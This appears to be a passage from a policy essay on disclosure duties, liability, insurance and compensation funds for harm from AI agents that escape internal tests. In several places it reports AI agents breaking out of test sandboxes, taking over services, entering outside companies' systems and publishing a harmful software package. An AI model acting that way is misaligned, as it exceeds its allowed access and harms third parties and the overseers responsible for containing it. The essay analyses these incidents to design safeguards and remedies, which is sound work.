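California's own rule for hazardous materials is stricter. According to Public.Law's *CA Health & Safety Code Section 25510*, a business that handles them must immediately report any release or "threatened release" to a local agency and the Office of Emergency Services, which also receives reports under SB 53. *Cal. Gov. Code § 8589.7* requires the office to inform other agencies immediately about a hazardous materials report, but the office can choose whether to pass on a report about an AI model.

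If a similar rule had applied to AI tests, OpenAI would have had to report a threatened escape by 5 July, when it found that its agents had taken over an internal service. Six days later, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. State officials could have asked to see the repairs before testing resumed, but they would have struggled to decide whom to warn, because the people at risk from an AI test, unlike a chemical plant's neighbours, can't be identified by where they live.

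Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, compares the July escapes to industrial accidents because the victims had no agreement with the developer covering the danger. He describes Hugging Face as simply downwind. In principle anyone with a connected machine could be downwind of an AI test, but the incidents so far suggest that four groups are closer than everyone else:

- organisations that hold something an agent would want, as Hugging Face seemed to hold answers to the test
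- organisations that resemble the target, such as the website that shared its name with a fictional company
- services an agent could use as tools, including software registries, email providers and cloud accounts
- people whose passwords or access tokens have already leaked

A developer can identify many of these neighbours before a test. It can look up the names of the test's fictional companies, list the sites that host material about the test, and ask the major registries for an emergency contact. It could warn a few dozen organisations directly and leave the rest to the public notice. This method won't find everyone. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company that nobody could have identified beforehand.

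National cybersecurity agencies and the operators of shared services could help reach people the developer can't identify. When Anthropic's model put a harmful package on a public software registry, Anthropic gave the registry's staff technical details to help them recognise the attack. The registry is much better placed than Anthropic to work out who downloaded the package. A standing committee of such organisations could also do some of the local planners' work by agreeing in advance who would contact whom after an escape.

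### When notice could do harm

A notice can help criminals if it announces that a developer's agents have found a flaw in widely used software, because other attackers could exploit the flaw before the maker has fixed it. Details of a victim's weak security could also attract more intruders. These are good reasons to give different people different information. The software's maker needs to know about the flaw, the victim needs the full story of its own break-in, and the public can wait for the technical details until a repair is available. There is a similar compromise in the right-to-know law, which lets a company ask officials not to tell the public exactly where on its site it keeps a chemical. The danger to security doesn't justify keeping the break-in from the victim, who is best able to repair the damage.

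Too many warnings would also be useless, because people would stop reading them. Developers run thousands of tests, and hardly any affect outsiders. Telling each of the 9,000 owners that an agent had scanned their machine would probably worry them needlessly, since such scans are routine. Anthropic could instead publish the dates and network addresses of the scans, so that anyone concerned could check their own records. An owner whose system ran the agent's code should get an individual warning, even if the developer has found no damage.

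The most serious objection is that notices invite lawsuits, so a duty to send them could discourage developers from looking for harm at all. Ramakrishnan argues that a company's own investigation can give claimants evidence, otherwise hard to obtain, that its model caused the damage and that managers knew about the danger. Evidence that managers knew may lead to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive to stay ignorant, but regulators often force them to test and report. AI developers face much weaker rules, and society depends heavily on them to discover the risks.

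Under strict liability, a victim would no longer need evidence of carelessness, but Ramakrishnan thinks this could make the problem worse. The victim would still have to prove whose model caused the harm. That proof would matter more because it would be the only remaining obstacle to compensation, so a developer could protect itself by keeping fewer records. Under negligence, by contrast, poor record-keeping might itself count as carelessness. Any law that makes developers pay for every intrusion during a dangerous test should therefore also require them to keep records and search them.

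A developer can have a strong financial incentive to stay silent. Suppose an escape causes $2 million of recoverable loss, and the victim has a 10% chance of discovering the cause without being told. The developer would pay $200,000 on average if it said nothing, and $2 million if it told the victim and the victim claimed everything. Silence would cost more only if courts added more than $18 million to the damages whenever they caught a developer hiding such an escape.

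The gap is smaller if many victims don't claim. If only one in four did, telling would cost an expected $500,000, and extra damages of just over $3 million would be enough to make telling cheaper than staying silent. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would still be too small, even if the RAISE Act covered such an escape. The example's figures are invented and leave out damage to a company's reputation, but a low chance of discovery is realistic, since at least two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing.

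Anthropic searched its records and told the victims anyway. Companies don't act only on calculations like this, and a developer that sells itself as trustworthy has much to lose from a cover-up. But later developers may be more cautious about disclosure, because California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies heavily on facts that OpenAI published.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for harm, disclose it, or hire competent independent investigators. Directors and senior managers who neglected to hire such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. All these penalties depend on somebody uncovering the harm, so regulators would also need to inspect test records regularly.

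Developers would risk less by reporting incidents if their reports were protected. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. The aviation regulator generally won't punish a pilot for an accidental violation that the pilot reports within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could fully protect reports of near misses, in which no outsider has lost anything. After a real escape, the state could agree not to seek fines based on a prompt and complete report, provided that the developer had told the victims and kept the records. The victims should keep their right to compensation and to see the evidence about their own systems, so that protecting the developer doesn't leave them worse off.

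SB 53 keeps reports confidential but doesn't offer this kind of immunity. It protects some employees who report dangers, which helps when a company would rather not know about them. But San Francisco Public Press notes that the final version covers only staff in critical safety roles and leaves out contractors. So it probably wouldn't protect an engineer at an outside testing firm who reported an open internet connection.

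## Insurance and the ability to pay

A victim that learns of an escape and wins its case can collect only what the developer can pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could easily have paid damages after the 2026 incidents, but a small testing firm might struggle to, and a catastrophe could bankrupt any developer. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay "judgment-proof". This problem affects both how careful companies are before an accident and how much victims receive after one.

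Suppose an experiment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion. If the developer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $10 million, or 1% of the total. A $50 million precaution that removed the whole risk would prevent $1 billion in expected losses, but it would save the developer only $10 million. Higher damages awards wouldn't help, because the developer couldn't pay them.

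### Whether negligence works better near bankruptcy

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for catastrophes, using the example of a developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage if the developer chose the more profitable way and $1 trillion if it chose the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer way. A negligence rule gives it one, because if it chose the safer way, a jury could find that it had been careful and let it keep its assets.

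A second example, in one of his footnotes, gives enough figures to test this. In it, a possible catastrophe would cost $200 billion, and the developer has $5 billion and can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost plus expected liability, if always liable | Cost plus expected harm to everyone |
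|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic level. A negligence rule works better if a court would accept the advanced level as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But a court that weighed costs against harm would demand the comprehensive level, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then go back to the basic level, because complying would cost it $200 million, while the basic level would cost it $60 million even if it were certain to lose in court.

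Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can improve incentives near bankruptcy, but only for precautions that cost less than the developer stands to lose. He adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can argue for better testing because it might save the company in court, which seems realistic. But under negligence, victims don't get even the $5 billion if the developer met the standard and the catastrophe happened anyway.

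### What insurance can and cannot do

Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for part of the risk in advance. The insurer can then pay victims even if the developer goes bankrupt. It can also refuse to cover developers that won't check their test machines for open connections, and it can charge careless developers more. In the earlier example of 100,000 test runs, monitoring saved outsiders about $6.8 million. If the developer had to pay for all such harm, an insurer that priced the risk accurately could lower the premium by the same amount.

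Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that insurers' checks are most likely to outweigh this problem for catastrophic accidents that don't involve a company's products, because customers do less to punish those. A catastrophic escape from an internal test would be such an accident. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in more AI insurance, though it didn't fund the article.

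Some risks are too large or too poorly understood for insurers to price. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use six conditions for an insurable risk:

- Losses happen by chance.
- The insurer can estimate how likely and how severe they are.
- One policyholder's loss doesn't usually coincide with everyone else's.
- The largest possible loss has a limit.
- Both sides can afford the premium.
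- The policyholder didn't intend the loss, and cover doesn't make it reckless.

An ordinary break-in during a test meets most of these conditions. It fits the third least well, because one testing firm's mistake affected several developers in 2026, and a single insurer might have covered them all. A catastrophe would also fail the second and fourth. Insurers have few incidents for pricing even ordinary break-ins, and their data will quickly become outdated as agents improve. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the tasks agents can complete alone are twice as long as they were roughly four months earlier.

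### AI exclusions and new AI policies

Most ordinary business policies used to make no mention of AI, so insurers covered AI-related losses without having decided to. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares this "silent AI" with the hacking losses that insurers found themselves covering about twenty years ago. Insurers responded by excluding cyberattacks from general policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

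The same process has begun for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability insurance. The exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, including systems that write code. A developer with this exclusion in its policy would probably have to pay the damages itself if an escaped agent injured someone.

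Other insurers have considered limits. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reported in April that draft terms at QBE and Beazley would cap payouts for certain AI losses at about 10% of a policy's value. Beazley said its draft terms weren't in any active policy, and QBE said it wasn't narrowing its core cover. The American insurer AIG had earlier asked regulators to approve exclusions.

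Businesses can also buy insurance written for AI. Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched a liability policy backed by the Lloyd's market in April 2025. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million for separate AI liability policies. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, 14 of which explicitly offer AI cover. Their comparison shows what insurers advertise, but a court deciding a claim would look at the contract.

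These insurance products mostly cover poor performance, false answers and copyright claims, which worry businesses that use AI. A $50 million limit might be enough for most break-ins like those of 2026, if the policy covered them, but a $1 trillion loss would be 20,000 times that limit. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think cover worth billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Even then, they expect the worst risks to need government support and a dedicated fund shared by developers.

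### Whether cyber insurance would pay after an escape

A victim's own cyber policy is probably its best chance of quick payment. Such policies usually cover forensic investigation, system recovery and lost business, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Negligence law tends to exclude much the same costs.

The law firm Reed Smith warns that most cyber policies refer to unauthorised access by a person, so an insurer might argue that access by an AI agent doesn't count. That argument seems weak when an outsider's agents enter a victim's systems with stolen credentials, as happened to Hugging Face. QBE told Claims Journal that its cyber policies still pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Morgan Lewis (2026) describes a harder case, in which a company gives an agent access to repair its network and loses data when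 the agent goes too far. The company authorised the access at first, and it is a user of the agent rather than an outsider.

An insurer that has paid a victim can usually take over the victim's claim and sue the developer. The insurer would face the same rule against recovering purely financial losses, but it would have less reason than Hugging Face to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A small website owner without a cyber policy would have no insurer to bring such a claim.

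The developer's own insurance is less likely to pay. Cyber policies mainly cover attacks on a company's own systems, but here the company's model attacked someone else. General liability policies cover injury and physical damage, so they may not pay for stolen data even without an AI exclusion. Policies for professional mistakes mostly cover claims from clients. If a developer resumed testing after several warnings, an insurer might also argue that the developer expected the harm. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* finds that cyber insurance has broadly kept pace with attackers who use AI, but distinguishes the OpenAI incident because the system adapted its own approach.

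Insurers haven't settled which policies cover such losses. In September the insurer AXA XL described four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and a faulty output that harms a third party. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that AXA XL didn't say which policy would pay for each.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies wanted a limit on their liability before they would build nuclear reactors. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to the end of 2065. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how the system pays for an accident at a large reactor:

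1. The owner must buy the most private liability insurance available, currently $500 million for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds $15 billion.
3. A surcharge of 5% on those shared payments can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, where the industry's liability stops.
4. Congress decides whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the law doesn't say where the money would come from.

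Owners must also waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims needn't prove carelessness. The government makes a firmer promise in two other cases. It covers damage above the required insurance at small reactors, up to a total of $560 million, and it protects contractors at Energy Department sites up to $16.6 billion.

Ordinary American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, but victims can turn to this system instead. No such system exists for harms that fall under the new AI exclusions.

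Insurers can pay quickly from the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adds that the insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, though the last lawsuit ended only in 2003. No American accident has needed the second layer. Payment from it could be slow. Each reactor's owner pays at most $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

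Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy. An owner pays nothing for the risk of damage above it, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has reportedly caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear over $42 billion.

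Supporters reply that the Act guarantees victims money they might otherwise get much later or not at all. They have a point, since bankruptcy would also limit what one electricity company could pay, probably to a far lower amount. But this is a better argument for compulsory insurance and shared payments than for the cap, which lets a company keep any assets left after paying its share even if some victims go unpaid.

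### Proposals to adapt the nuclear system to AI

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes requiring developers to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay by itself. He doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and thinks it would mostly lead developers to scale back their activity.

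His main argument for making insurance compulsory is that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns an uncertain future loss into a bill they have to pay now. He also expects insurers of rare disasters to inspect developers and fund safety research, as they do in nuclear power. A body set up by the nuclear industry once got a company's chief executive removed by sending the board and the regulator the warnings that the company had ignored.

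In his 2025 article, Trout prefers an insurance requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine losses. It would encourage developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. It would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because that would mostly move money within one company.

*Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 proposal, also treats nuclear power as the closest parallel, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five developers had to raise $15 billion between them, each would owe $3 billion, and the accident might already have bankrupted one of them. The others might share the weakness that caused it.

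The law would also have to define an AI accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over the definition, whereas radiation is fairly easy to measure. The paper describes Europe's nuclear arrangements, which combine at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from several governments together. Cover from several governments would suit AI agents that operate across borders, but the total of €1.5 billion is small compared with the worst harms people fear from AI.

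*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance scheme for risks that no private insurer would accept. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on how much computing it used and its estimated danger. Independent experts and developers would estimate the danger in a regular survey. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. The fees would help fund safety research.

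Trout designed this scheme partly to avoid a flaw in the old nuclear fees, which depended on a reactor's power output and so gave its owner little reason to run it more safely. The scheme could have the same flaw for internal tests. A developer that checks its sandbox should pay less than one that trains an identical model and doesn't, so the survey would need to ask about testing as well as training. Developers have a reason to understate their risks, and Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. He accepts that the survey method needs more testing.

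### Weil's punitive damages

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that ordinary damages can deal with insurable harms, but that nobody could enforce a judgment after a large enough catastrophe. He therefore wants developers to pay for the risk of catastrophe when they cause smaller accidents of a kind connected with it. Courts would add punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

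Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one claimant's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- **S** is the punitive damages the claimant receives.
- **N** is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, judged when the developer acted.
- **C_P** is the claimant's own loss, and **C_T** is the total expected loss for which people could collect damages.
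- **E_P** measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving one halves the other, it equals 1.
- **E_A** is the average of that measure across all the smaller harms.

In the example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, the developer could pay only $10 billion, so N, the expected loss beyond what it could pay, is $990 million. Suppose an agent under test causes a company $2 million of damage, out of $10 million that the developer should have expected its tests to cause. If precautions against the company's injury are about average at reducing the larger risk, the company receives one-fifth of N, or $198 million. If they are half as effective as average, it receives $99 million.

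The idea is attractive because it would give developers a reason to reduce catastrophic risk before any catastrophe. But the result depends heavily on N, which nobody knows how to measure well. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the award in the first case would fall to $19.8 million, and experts could easily disagree by more than that. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate whether a model could cause particular disasters and how likely it is to cause them, then add up the results. This would leave out every disaster they hadn't thought of. The two measures of precaution, E_P and E_A, are at least as hard to estimate.

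Weil defines C_T as expected harm, but suggests calculating it from the harm a model has actually done. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance of any smaller accident. If courts used the actual harm, the developer would pay N only one time in ten, so its expected payment would be a tenth of what Weil intends. Using the expected harm would correct this by making the award ten times larger. In the example, the claimants would then receive $9.9 billion in total, almost everything the developer has. If the danger were greater, the developer couldn't pay the punitive damages either.

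Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be acceptable, and an award of $198 million for a $2 million loss is 99 times the loss. Trout also thinks that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find, that juries' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might benefit more from spending money on good lawyers than on safety.

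In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that developers might learn to prevent the smaller accidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much to prevent catastrophe. He answers that this is why the formula gives so much weight to E_P. That correction is right in principle, but it makes the formula depend mostly on one of the numbers courts would find hardest to estimate.

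### No-fault funds and the small outsider

A no-fault fund pays people for a defined kind of harm, whether or not anyone was careless. How quickly it pays depends on how much else the victim has to prove. The American fund for vaccine injuries often takes two years or more, largely because it can be hard to tell whether a vaccine caused an illness. A fund for break-ins could usually establish the cause much faster from the developer's logs.

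The American system for oil spills is a better model. A victim first claims from the company responsible. If the company hasn't settled within 90 days, the victim can ask a national fund to pay, and the fund can then recover the money from the company. The fund also covers some lost earnings that don't result from damage to the claimant's own property. A fund for AI tests could similarly pay for investigation and repair whenever a test agent enters a system without authorisation. Ordinary liability insurance can cover those costs only if the law makes the developer liable for them.

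Consider the owner of a small website who spends $20,000 on cleaning up after an escaped agent and has no cyber insurance.

| Design | When the owner might receive money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence lawsuit | After years, unless the developer settles | Legal costs could exceed the claim |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Within months, if the insurer accepts the claim | It pays only what the developer legally owes |
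| Pool modelled on Price-Anderson | Possibly within days of a recognised catastrophe | It wouldn't cover an ordinary break-in |
| Weil's punitive damages | After a trial and probably appeals | Courts would have to estimate a catastrophic risk |
| No-fault fund on the oil-spill model | Soon after 90 days, or earlier if the developer pays | A legislature has to create and finance it |

The fund would probably pay this owner fastest. It could be faster still if it paid small claims at once and sought the money from the developer afterwards. Some people would exaggerate their costs, but the fund could ask for invoices and check their claims against the developer's records.

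A levy on developers could finance the fund. At Anthropic's rate of one intrusion in about 23,500 runs, and a hypothetical average cost of $2 million per intrusion, the levy would be about $85 a run before administrative costs. Developers with better containment should pay less, and the fund should recover what it can from whichever developer caused the harm, so that careful companies don't subsidize careless ones.

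Some victims will know that an AI agent entered their systems but not whose it was. Britain's motor insurers pay for a body that compensates people hit by drivers who can't be traced, and a fund for AI tests could do the same for these victims.
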